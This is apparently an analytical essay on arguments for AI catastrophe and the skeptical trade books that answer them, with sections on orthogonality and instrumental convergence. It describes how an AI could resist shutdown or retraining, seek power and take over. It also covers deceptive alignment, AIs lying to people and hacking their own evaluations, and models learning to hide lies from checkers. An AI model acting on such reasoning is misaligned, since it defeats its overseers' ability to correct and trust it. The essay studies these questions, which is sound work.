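# Which arguments for AI risk the skeptical trade books answer

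## The argument for AI catastrophe and the books that reject it

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently without a say in their own future. The argument took its modern form in the 2010s. In 2023 many senior AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several books for general readers reject the argument, for very different reasons. Their authors include computer scientists, a linguist, a sociologist, a psychologist, a science journalist and a novelist.

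The argument for AI catastrophe has several parts, and an author can refute one without refuting the others. So when a skeptical book calls the fear of AI unfounded, the useful question is which part of the argument it has refuted.

### The risk argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument for AI catastrophe its best-known early form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) restates it as six premises and gives each a rough probability. The bluntest version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem*, an online introduction from the same year, makes much of the same argument more briefly.

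These authors differ in wording and a great deal in confidence. Four claims recur, and together they make up the risk argument:

1. Orthogonality is the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A gifted chemist may spend a career on vaccines or on nerve gas, and skill at chemistry does not settle which.
2. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. One person wants to open a bakery and another wants to sail round the world, and both had better save money and look after their health.
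3. Misalignment from training is the claim that training which rewards good behavior can still produce a system with goals its developers did not intend. A child whose parents punish every lie they catch may learn honesty, or may learn to lie well.
4. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the claim is that this period could be too short for people to correct their mistakes. A driver who notices soft brakes in a car park can get them fixed. On a steep descent the same discovery comes rather late.

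The argument takes the claims in a different order to reach its conclusion. Training produces a very capable system whose goals differ from the intended ones (claim 3). Its ability does not guarantee that those goals will improve (claim 1). With almost any such goals, it has reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it, and to gather the means to do so (claim 2). People may discover this too late to act (claim 4).

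The standard illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It has no malice toward people, but they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and their bodies and cities contain atoms it could turn into more. So it kills them and turns the Earth into paper clips, then as much of space as it can reach.

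The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It takes the first two claims to their extreme. The machine has enormous ability but a silly goal, and that harmless-sounding goal gives it reasons to take lethal steps. The objection that nobody would give a machine such a goal therefore misses the purpose of the example. The example illustrates the third claim poorly, because the machine has exactly the goal its makers chose. MIRI calls picking the right goal "outer alignment" and getting any particular goal into the machine at all "inner alignment", and it considers inner alignment more fundamental. On that view, developers who tried to build a paperclip maximizer today would get a machine that pursued some other goal, and they would not know what that goal was.

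### Which claims the conclusion needs

The argument for AI catastrophe needs only a modest form of orthogonality, that a highly capable system can have bad goals. If greater intelligence reliably brought better goals, a misaligned system's goals would improve as it became more intelligent, and the argument would fail. The argument also requires that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intended. If it did, the remaining danger would be people using obedient machines for bad ends, which is a real but different danger.

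Instrumental convergence makes a faulty machine an opponent by giving it a reason to protect its goals. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not *try* to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. Like the contamination, a system with wrong goals but no reason to protect them might do great harm, but it would be passive.

Unlike the other ideas, a fast takeoff is not needed for the argument, as Carlsmith's six premises show. The premises are that, by 2070, (1) people will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion; (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy;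 (4) some deployed systems will seek power in this way, causing damage on the scale of a trillion dollars; (5) this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Premises 3 and 4 combine misalignment from training with instrumental convergence and assume orthogonality, but none of the six concerns the speed of takeoff. Carlsmith disagrees with the common assumption that the risk depends on a fast or sudden takeoff, and does not assume one.

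A slow takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe but doesn't remove any step that leads to it. Weak systems would misbehave first, in places where people can catch them, giving the world what Carlsmith calls warning shots. But Carlsmith gives reasons not to rely on these. People may notice a problem and still fail to solve it. Engineers who penalize a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict what people will notice. And some companies or governments may press ahead despite knowing the danger, for profit or for fear of a rival. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

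Refuting fast takeoff seriously weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it weakens Carlsmith's less. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the policy site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) points out that their case assumes a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs too powerful to stop. Kraus suspects that they assume this because they expect a sharp jump in ability. Without the jump, engineers could keep using each generation of systems to help make the next one safe.

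Carlsmith chose 2070 so that readers could imagine living to see the claims tested, but he notes that the main arguments do not depend on any particular deadline. A skeptic who answers "not soon" is therefore disputing the urgency of the risk rather than the main arguments for it.

Besides the four claims, the argument assumes that people can build machines this capable and that a machine that tried to take control would succeed. A skeptic can attack either assumption. Kraus disputes the second, objecting that intelligence is not the same as power and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would put real obstacles in the machine's way. If either assumption is false, the catastrophe does not happen, whatever is true about goals and training.

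It also matters how strong a conclusion the critic is attacking. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90 percent if governments take no aggressive action in the near term. Carlsmith's first estimate, for existential catastrophe by 2070, was about 5 percent, which rose to more than 10 percent in a May 2022 update. The estimate is a product in which each premise gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

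P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5)

A critic who shows that one premise is only half as likely as Carlsmith supposed cuts the overall estimate from 10 percent to 5. Reducing it to 0.1 percent would require shrinking the product of the probabilities a hundredfold. Carlsmith calls the numbers subjective and highly unstable, so they serve here only to illustrate the difference in scale. Casting doubt on one premise is therefore enough to answer writers who are certain of catastrophe, but answering the more modest version requires showing that the premises together are far less likely than Carlsmith supposed.

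### The skeptical books

The forerunner is *Enlightenment Now* (Viking, 2018), in which the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues at length that reason and science have made human life better. Its chapter on existential threats includes AI among the fears that Pinker considers overblown. The book predates ChatGPT and the other chatbots built on large language models (systems trained on vast quantities of text), but Pinker defended its position again in 2026. Carlsmith lists Pinker's objections among those that the six-premise version tries to answer.

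In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Belknap Press, 2021), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Erik Larson argues that AI hype is bad science and bad for science. The third chapter is titled "The Superintelligence Error". According to a review in The Wire Science, Larson wants to debunk the claim that true AI is inevitable, not the claim that it is possible.

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), they hold that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The book is more scholarly than popular. Routledge, an academic publisher, released it in 2022 and a revised and expanded edition in 2025, and it runs to more than 400 pages on the mind, language and the mathematics of complex systems. But it also addresses a popular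 fear. Its subtitle is "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", and a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), contrasted it with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would become "an immortal dictator" over humanity.

In *AI Snake Oil* (Princeton University Press, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out to help readers tell AI that works from AI that does not. Many of their examples concern software that supposedly predicts what people will do, such as commit crimes. Chapter 5, "Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat?", has sections on expert opinion, accelerating progress, rogue AI and a global ban.

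Adam Becker is a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics. His book *More Everything Forever* (Becker, 2025) challenges the futures that technology billionaires promise, from space colonies to immortality, and discusses catastrophic AI in chapter 3. Becker agreed in an interview, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), that the book aims to keep those billionaires from setting the terms on which everyone else discusses the future. On this account, fear of a rogue AI is another product of the ideology behind their promises.

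In *The AI Con* (2025; Harper in the United States, The Bodley Head in Britain), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna want to make readers resistant to hype, and they regard "AI" itself as a marketing term. They discuss catastrophic risk in chapter 6, "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense", and on the opening pages, where one sentence mentions both the paperclip maximizer and the Terminator.

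The newest of these books, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* by the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow, came out in June 2026 (its American publisher is MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux). Doctorow asks whom a technology serves and whom it controls. A "reverse centaur" is a person whose employer has made them a machine's assistant, like a warehouse worker who keeps to a pace set by software. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* (2026), an admiring but critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a dismissal of superintelligence from page 149 and reports that the book calls catastrophic AI risk "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

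### Denying a premise and denying a hearing

Landgrebe and Smith deny the first premise of the risk argument, that people could build the machine it describes. They argue mathematically that this is impossible, and readers can check their proof. If it holds, the risk argument fails.

In their opening chapter, Bender and Hanna instead object to estimating p(doom), slang for the probability a person assigns to AI destroying humanity. Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests at a 2023 Senate forum to state theirs. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) "the wrong metric and the wrong framing", a ruse that distracts the public with imaginary scenarios while real people suffer wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. They want to discard the framing altogether rather than offer a lower estimate than the guests gave.

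*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the two is false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful, humanity bans the research, the powerful systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. An author who denies a premise, rather than refusing to consider the argument, has told one of these survival stories or something close to it, and readers can then ask how likely the story is.

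Ignoring an argument for AI risk without refuting it can be sensible. Nobody has time to examine every prediction of catastrophe, and who is making a claim, and on what evidence, is a fair guide to whether it is worth examining. A person can reasonably throw away a letter announcing a lottery win without proving it false. But reasons for ignoring the risk argument don't show that it is false, and a reader who finishes a book believing they do is mistaken.

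Most of these authors both dispute the argument's premises and dismiss the argument as not worth considering. The line that the Doctorow review quotes from page 149 disputes a premise by saying that more chips and more data will never turn a word-guessing program into a superintelligence. The "marketing ploy" line is a dismissal. The reviewer's main complaint is that such dismissals end up replacing objections to the premises.

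### The engagement grade

Complaints that a skeptical author has attacked a straw man are common and hard to assess in bulk. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) makes many such complaints against Becker, including that Becker's book treats concern about AI as if it depended on smooth exponential progress. Wood campaigns on the other side, has a book on the subject, and is plainly furious, but that does not make the complaints wrong. The way to settle them is to check how the author handled each claim.

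The engagement grade rates one book's treatment of one claim on a four-step scale, so the same book can score high on takeoff and low on orthogonality. The examples below are invented, and all concern instrumental convergence, in particular the idea that a machine would have reason to resist shutdown.

| Grade | Treatment of the claim | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Absent | The author covers AI in hiring, policing and art, and never raises the question of shutdown. |
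| 1 | Mentioned or misstated | The author writes that machines have no survival instinct and so will never mind the off switch. |
| 2 | Fairly stated, and a premise disputed | The author explains that a machine cannot finish a job while it is off, then argues that a chatbot has no job that outlasts the conversation. |
| 3 | The standard reply answered too | The author adds that companies are now building agents for projects that last months, and argues that engineers can give such agents a fixed stopping time without making them useless. |

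The grade 1 example is a misstatement because the claim never relied on an instinct. MIRI says it is enough for the system to be highly capable and directed at a goal, because the system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it is still running.

The grade measures only how much a book engages with the argument. The imaginary author at grade 3 may still be wrong about stopping times, and the one at grade 1 may be right that machines will let people switch them off. Giving a 0 requires checking the book's text or index, because a topic missing from a review may still be in the book. A low grade is not always a fault. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can build such a machine, they don't need to explain how its training might go wrong.

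## Orthogonality: whether greater intelligence brings better goals

Orthogonality is the claim that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise. Many people expect that such a machine would notice that covering the Earth in paper clips is pointless and find something better to do. The argument for AI risk fails if intelligence has to bring this kind of wisdom.

### What Bostrom claims

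Bostrom named the thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, where he describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that a mind could exist with nearly every combination of the two. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, whatever the end is.

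The word "nearly" covers a few odd cases that don't help a skeptic much. A very simple mind can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a machine whose final goal was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Many computer scientists find the thesis obvious because of the textbook model of a rational agent. The agent considers each action *a* open to it, estimates how probable that action makes each outcome *o*, and multiplies the probability by how much it values the outcome. Then it picks the action with the highest total:

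value of action *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

P is the agent's picture of how the world works. U, for "utility", is a score for how well each outcome meets the agent's goals. In this model, intelligence consists of having an accurate P and searching quickly through many actions, while the goals are all in U. A programmer can replace U without changing anything else. If the programmer reverses the scores in a chess program, the program will search for ways to lose as skillfully as it used to search for ways to win.

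Large language models, unlike the textbook model, have no separate slot for goals. Training shapes their knowledge and tendencies together by adjusting the same billions of numbers. So while the textbook model is good evidence that a very intelligent system could have terrible goals, it provides little evidence of how often real training would produce one.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Orthogonality can refer to two claims. The possibility version, which Bostrom states, is that a mind could combine great ability with terrible goals. The practical version is that such minds are about as easy to build as benevolent ones, so making a system more capable doesn't make it more benevolent.

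The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts that intelligence and goals could be orthogonal but doubts that they will be in practice. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he considers a machine that masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never applies it to its own goal of making paper clips. He grants that this could happen but thinks it would need explaining. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that he does not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In the comments, he compares this to the belief that having a PhD makes nobody less likely to become a Nazi. He is skeptical of strong forms of that belief too, though he doesn't think the answer is obvious.

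This doubt has some merit, because a system that learns chemistry from human writing is also trained on a great deal about fairness, cruelty and keeping promises, and it could pick up some attachment to moral values along with its knowledge of chemistry. But the risk argument depends only on the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis, together with a separate claim about training.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lays out the usual argument before criticizing it. One premise is that superhuman systems with goals will probably want outcomes about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. In that argument, this is probable because people don't know how to point a machine at human goals and because useful goals that stop short of disaster appear hard to find, not because of orthogonality.

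A skeptic can fairly ask for evidence here. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments, with parables and analogies in place of proof. The complaint is weak against the version of the orthogonality thesis that claims only possibility, since one coherent story is enough to show that something could exist. It is much stronger against a claim about what training usually does, because stories don't show how often something happens.

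Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Orthogonality therefore means only that developers can't rely on intelligence alone to give an AI good goals. It doesn't rule out supplying them in some other way.

### Pinker's two arguments

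Pinker makes his case in *Enlightenment Now*, and Popular Science published an adapted version of the passage in 2018 as *We’re told to fear robots*. He answers two scenarios, each with a separate argument.

In the first scenario a machine sets out to rule the world. Pinker thinks that people who fear this have confused intelligence with motivation. Goals, he writes, are "extraneous to the intelligence", and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human beings happen to combine reasoning with a taste for dominating rivals, because natural selection is a competitive process and built both into the same brain. Engineers could just as easily build something like the shmoos, the obliging blobs in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. (The introduction to an essay by Pinker, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated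 Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes his charge that AI dystopias project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.)

Some readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a post about a 2022 exchange, suspected that Pinker had never read about the orthogonality thesis. Perhaps he hadn't, but he had more or less stated it in 2018. The shmoo and the paperclip maximizer are both brilliant and have absurd final goals, and both are possible because intelligence does not determine goals. Pinker correctly concludes from this that a clever machine need not be hostile, but Bostrom is also right that, for the same reason, it need not be friendly or want to spare people.

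The other scenario is what Pinker calls the Value Alignment Problem, in which people give a machine a goal and it follows the goal literally. It might flood a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or put everyone on a dopamine drip because it was told to make people happy. Pinker calls these cases, and the paper clips, "self-refuting". He argues that they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

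His reason is that good sense is part of intelligence itself. He argues that an intelligent system must be able to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to work out what a speaker means. He says a robot would hear "Kill the light" and shoot the lamp only in a television comedy.

He was right about the lamp. Today's chatbots easily understand idioms like that one, and no programmer had to write a rule for it. The old story of a genie too literal-minded to understand its orders is now less plausible as a picture of AI.

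### Knowing what people want and caring about it

The standard reply to Pinker is that an AI could understand what people want and still not care about it. Rob Bensinger, who later helped write MIRI's *The Problem*, used this reply as the title of a 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A tax adviser who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislature intended, and a good con artist may understand a lonely widower better than his own children do. More insight into other people would make both better at their work without affecting their consciences.

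Pinker's dam can be put into the textbook model. Suppose the machine scores each outcome like this:

U = (closeness of the water to its target level) + *w* × (number of people unharmed)

The weight *w* sets how much the safety of the people in the town counts in the machine's goal. If *w* is zero, the machine can predict every drowning correctly and still open the gates whenever that brings the water a centimeter closer to the target. Greater intelligence would improve its predictions without changing *w*. Pinker is right that an intelligent agent can balance conflicting goals, but only if the agent itself has those goals.

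ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces a shorter passage in which the same slip is easier to see. Pinker argues that a system which pursued one goal, such as making paper clips, "while being oblivious to every other goal" would be "artificially stupid" rather than artificially intelligent. "Oblivious" can mean unaware or unconcerned. A machine that doesn't know people object to becoming paper clips is certainly stupid, but one that knows and gives the objection no weight can be highly intelligent by the definition Pinker uses, the ability "to deploy novel means to attain a goal". He therefore relies on two inconsistent positions, though either might be defensible alone. He separates goals from intelligence to dismiss the conquering robot, then counts decent goals as part of intelligence to dismiss the paperclip maximizer.

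Real systems also provide some evidence. Aaronson notes that AIs have already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria for their own evaluation. A successful lie is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, since it usually depends on a fairly good idea of what the listener will believe.

Pinker makes a better argument in the same passage, about engineers rather than intelligence. Developers want machines that do what people mean. They build them step by step, test them before relying on them, and adjust them constantly. If a machine understands people's intentions, its developers can train it to act on that understanding. In the dam example, they can try to give *w* a healthy value.

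That is a serious reason for optimism, and it is compatible with orthogonality. The dispute is then over the claim about training. The gap between knowing and caring makes that claim harder to test, because a machine that understands what its testers hope to see can pass without sharing their hopes.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Pinker had a chance to answer this reply on September 20, 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged him on X to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that staged debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologized for any offense but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser". He also listed his arguments and invited a response.

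*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) begins with Pinker's argument that people who predict catastrophe treat intelligence as a quantity of power, on a scale from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. Pinker counters that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

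If Pinker is right, the orthogonality thesis is badly worded, because it refers to *levels* of intelligence. Alexander answers that the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is enough. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model will surpass human beings. He reminds Pinker that in 2022 they argued about simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to solve them, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 solved them easily, and by the time of the letter an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

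Alexander adds that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists have long found this in people, and other researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The pattern also holds across successive AI models. The ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each.

Alexander is more convincing here, at least on whether machines keep getting more capable in all areas. But this dispute hardly affects the orthogonality thesis, which can be restated in terms of skills instead of levels of intelligence. A machine could be superb at persuasion, chemistry and computer security, mediocre at poetry, and still have almost any final goal. Pinker's first argument also doesn't answer the reply about knowing and caring, because it concerns how capable a machine could become, not what the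 machine would do with its abilities.

If skills that nobody trained for emerge together, as Alexander's evidence suggests, perhaps some decency emerges with them, which would be awkward for his own side. The animal studies he cites don't suggest this, since they measure problem-solving and not kindness, but Aaronson's doubt about the practical version of orthogonality is similar.

In late November, Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose subtitle lists intelligence, consciousness and altruism among its subjects. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir. Robbins also mentions in passing his description of extinction estimates as "moods with decimal points". According to Robbins, Alexander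 holds that a machine can have goals beyond what its builders intended. If so, Alexander is defending the right claim, the one about training. The satire includes no answer from Pinker to the point about caring, but a satire is weak evidence of what a fifty-page essay contains. The criticism that Pinker omits this point therefore rests on the 2018 passage.

### Whether reflection would make a machine kinder

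Unlike Pinker, Becker seems to deny orthogonality outright. Wood, the hostile reviewer, reports that *More Everything Forever* suggests an AI able to reflect on itself would be kinder. This argument at least addresses the right premise. People do sometimes become better by thinking hard about what they want, and a machine with a superhuman capacity for thought might do the same.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had argued along related lines in a popular talk that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, so a real paperclip maximizer would probably get distracted and write poems about paper clips. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers the talk point by point. Complex motives are not necessarily kind, since humans have them and still run factory farms.

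Reflection has a similar limitation, because a mind needs some standard to judge whether a goal is worth having. A man who reflects on his ambition and decides to spend more time with his children is weighing that ambition against a love he already had. A machine that cared only about paper clips could reflect at length and conclude only that it should make more of them. For Becker's suggestion to work, the machine's construction or training must already have given it some concern for others, which reflection could then strengthen.

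Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the paperclip maximizer on page 168 of *AI Snake Oil*, under the heading "Rogue AI?". In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the thought experiment as a story about an AI that obeys instructions too literally. In their example, someone sends a robot to buy paper clips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They argue that a system without common sense would fail in small jobs like this long before anyone gave it large ones.

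This adds a mechanism to Pinker's engineering argument, and it deals well with a machine that misunderstands its instructions. It doesn't deal with a machine that understands them but doesn't care, because that machine would pay for the paper clips as long as anyone was watching. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility in the essay as "deceptive alignment" and classify it as an important but manageable engineering problem. Their confidence rests on what developers can detect, not on an expectation that cleverer machines will have better goals.

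### Consciousness in place of goals

Other skeptical writers change the subject, apparently without noticing. Bender and Hanna write of "sentient" machines, and Doctorow of a "conscious being". These words describe something that can feel or has experiences of some kind, but the risk argument is about what a machine does and doesn't depend on either.

In this argument, a system has a goal if it picks actions that bring about a certain outcome and changes course when something gets in the way. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense, though nobody thinks it longs to win. A guided missile also has a goal, since it turns when its target turns, and it endangers the pilot of the target plane whether or not it feels anything.

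In Robbins's satire, Rand protests that a machine "wants nothing", and many people say this in earnest. They can restate the risk argument instead of rejecting it, by replacing "the machine wants paper clips" with "the machine selects whichever actions lead to the most paper clips". Every later step still follows, including the one in which people interfere with making paper clips.

The substitution appeals to skeptics because there is little agreement that any machine feels anything, so if the danger depended on feeling, readers could ignore it until someone built a sentient computer. But a proof that computers can never be conscious would not make a capable one safe, and might even be bad news. Much of people's consideration for one another comes from sharing each other's pains and pleasures, and a machine that felt nothing would lack that source of restraint. A reader who hopes, with Becker,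 that a self-reflecting AI would be kind has some reason to hope that it would also be conscious.

Pinker does not make this mistake. In his answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he points out that the computational theory of mind can explain how a system accesses and reports information, but has never explained subjective experience. On that account, how well a machine solves problems is a separate question from whether it feels anything.

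A related but legitimate objection would be that advanced AI systems will not have goals even in the thin sense that a chess program does. MIRI separates the claim that such systems will behave in a goal-oriented way from the claim that their goals will be wrong, and AI Impacts also treats goal-directedness as a separate premise. AI Impacts reports that goals are expected because they make a system commercially valuable and because training can produce them unintentionally. It also mentions "coherence arguments", which may imply that a system with some tendency to pursue goals will develop a stronger one. Bender, Hanna and Doctorow could dispute all of this without mentioning consciousness. If they were right, the thesis would still be true of possible minds, but it would not apply to the machines that companies are building.

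### Two notions of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue directly against orthogonality in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?* (2022). They reduce the standard argument for AI risk to two premises: that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They claim that "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

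They argue that the premise about losing control needs *general* intelligence, the broad human kind raised to a much higher degree, while orthogonality needs only *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to ends it has been given. If a company tells a machine to sell more of a soft drink, instrumental intelligence covers pricing, advertising and, for a machine without scruples, poisoning a competitor's product. General intelligence also includes the ability to ask whether soft drinks matter that much.

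An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning partway through. (Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark.) Müller and Cannon also consider whether using one meaning throughout would repair the argument. They reply that if both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality is false, because a generally intelligent machine could question its goals. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they see no reason to expect a machine that escapes human control. They still allow that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do a great deal of damage if people designed or used it badly.

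The best answer accepts the instrumental meaning of "intelligence" in both premises and argues that the premise about losing control still holds. To outmaneuver people, a machine has to predict what they will do, make plans, persuade, and solve scientific and technical problems. These are all ways of reaching ends. Carlsmith's first premise describes the dangerous system by abilities of this kind and does not require it to consider whether its purpose is worthwhile.

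Müller and Cannon could respond that a machine can't be good at pursuing goals without also being able to rethink them. Good scientists drop unpromising questions and reconsider what they are trying to find out, and a mind unable to do that would be too rigid to defeat anyone. But scientists usually drop intermediate goals, which a capable machine would also need to revise all the time. Revising them to serve a fixed final goal is itself an instrumental skill. The machine could even write an excellent essay on whether its final goal was good and still keep pursuing that goal.

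To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would also have to claim that anyone who truly understands what is right will be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Some philosophers hold a view of this sort, known as moral internalism. It is controversial even as an account of human beings, since people seem able to see that an act is wrong and not care. Müller and Cannon would also have to claim that there are moral truths for a machine to discover. Even then, a slight motivation to do right would not be enough, because stronger goals could outweigh it.

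Müller and Cannon have a good case against anyone who infers catastrophe directly from superintelligence and orthogonality. Their case is weaker against the risk argument when it includes its claim about training. Their remaining objection is close to Aaronson's doubt: in practice, the training that makes a machine broadly capable may also incline it to question bad goals by something like human standards. Whether it does depends on how real systems turn out, not on how we define intelligence.

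### How the books score

Müller and Cannon would earn a 3 on the engagement scale, because they state the thesis fairly, dispute it, and address the first reply a defender would make. On present evidence, none of the skeptical books scores as high. Two grades are provisional, because Becker's is based on Wood's report and Narayanan and Kapoor's relies on their later essay.

| Book | Grade | Reason |
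| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | 2 | He separates goals from intelligence clearly and disputes the paperclip story, but treats indifference as misunderstanding. |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | 2 (provisional) | He disputes the thesis itself by appealing to self-reflection. |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | 2 (provisional) | They discuss the paperclip maximizer and expect early failures to expose such a machine. The essay alone would earn a 3. |
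| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | 1 | They put sentience in the place of goals. |
| Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | 1 | He puts consciousness in the place of goals. |
| Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | None | His main argument is about whether true AI is inevitable, whatever its goals. |
| Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | None | They argue that nobody can build the machine in the first place. |

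## Instrumental convergence: whether AI would seek power and could gain it

A machine with a strange goal, such as calculating the digits of π, would be harmless if it were content to use the computer it already had. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, it probably would not be content, because it could calculate more digits if it got a second computer and kept people from unplugging the first.

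The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed this idea in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping its final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A paperclip maximizer, for example, has a reason to avoid being retrained to dislike paper clips, because that change in its goals would leave the world with fewer of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of these intermediate goals are ways of gaining or keeping power, and writers such as Carlsmith speak simply of power-seeking.

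Philosophers have mostly questioned whether such a machine would seek power, but the best reply in the skeptical books is that it would not gain much power.

### One switch and four outcomes

Suppose that people are about to switch an agent off. If it lets them, outcome A follows. If it stays on, it can bring about whichever it likes of B, C and D. Nobody knows its goals, so give each of the four outcomes a random score between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest score, and three of the four require the agent to be running:

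P(the agent's favorite requires staying on) = 3/4

If staying on leads to *n* outcomes instead of three, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 percent when *n* is 99. The agent in this example stays on because most of the outcomes it might want are available only if it does, not because it fears death.

Staying on also raises the agent's expected score. If all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, A scores 0.5 on average, while the best of B, C and D averages 0.75. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power in roughly this way, as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged across the goals it might have.

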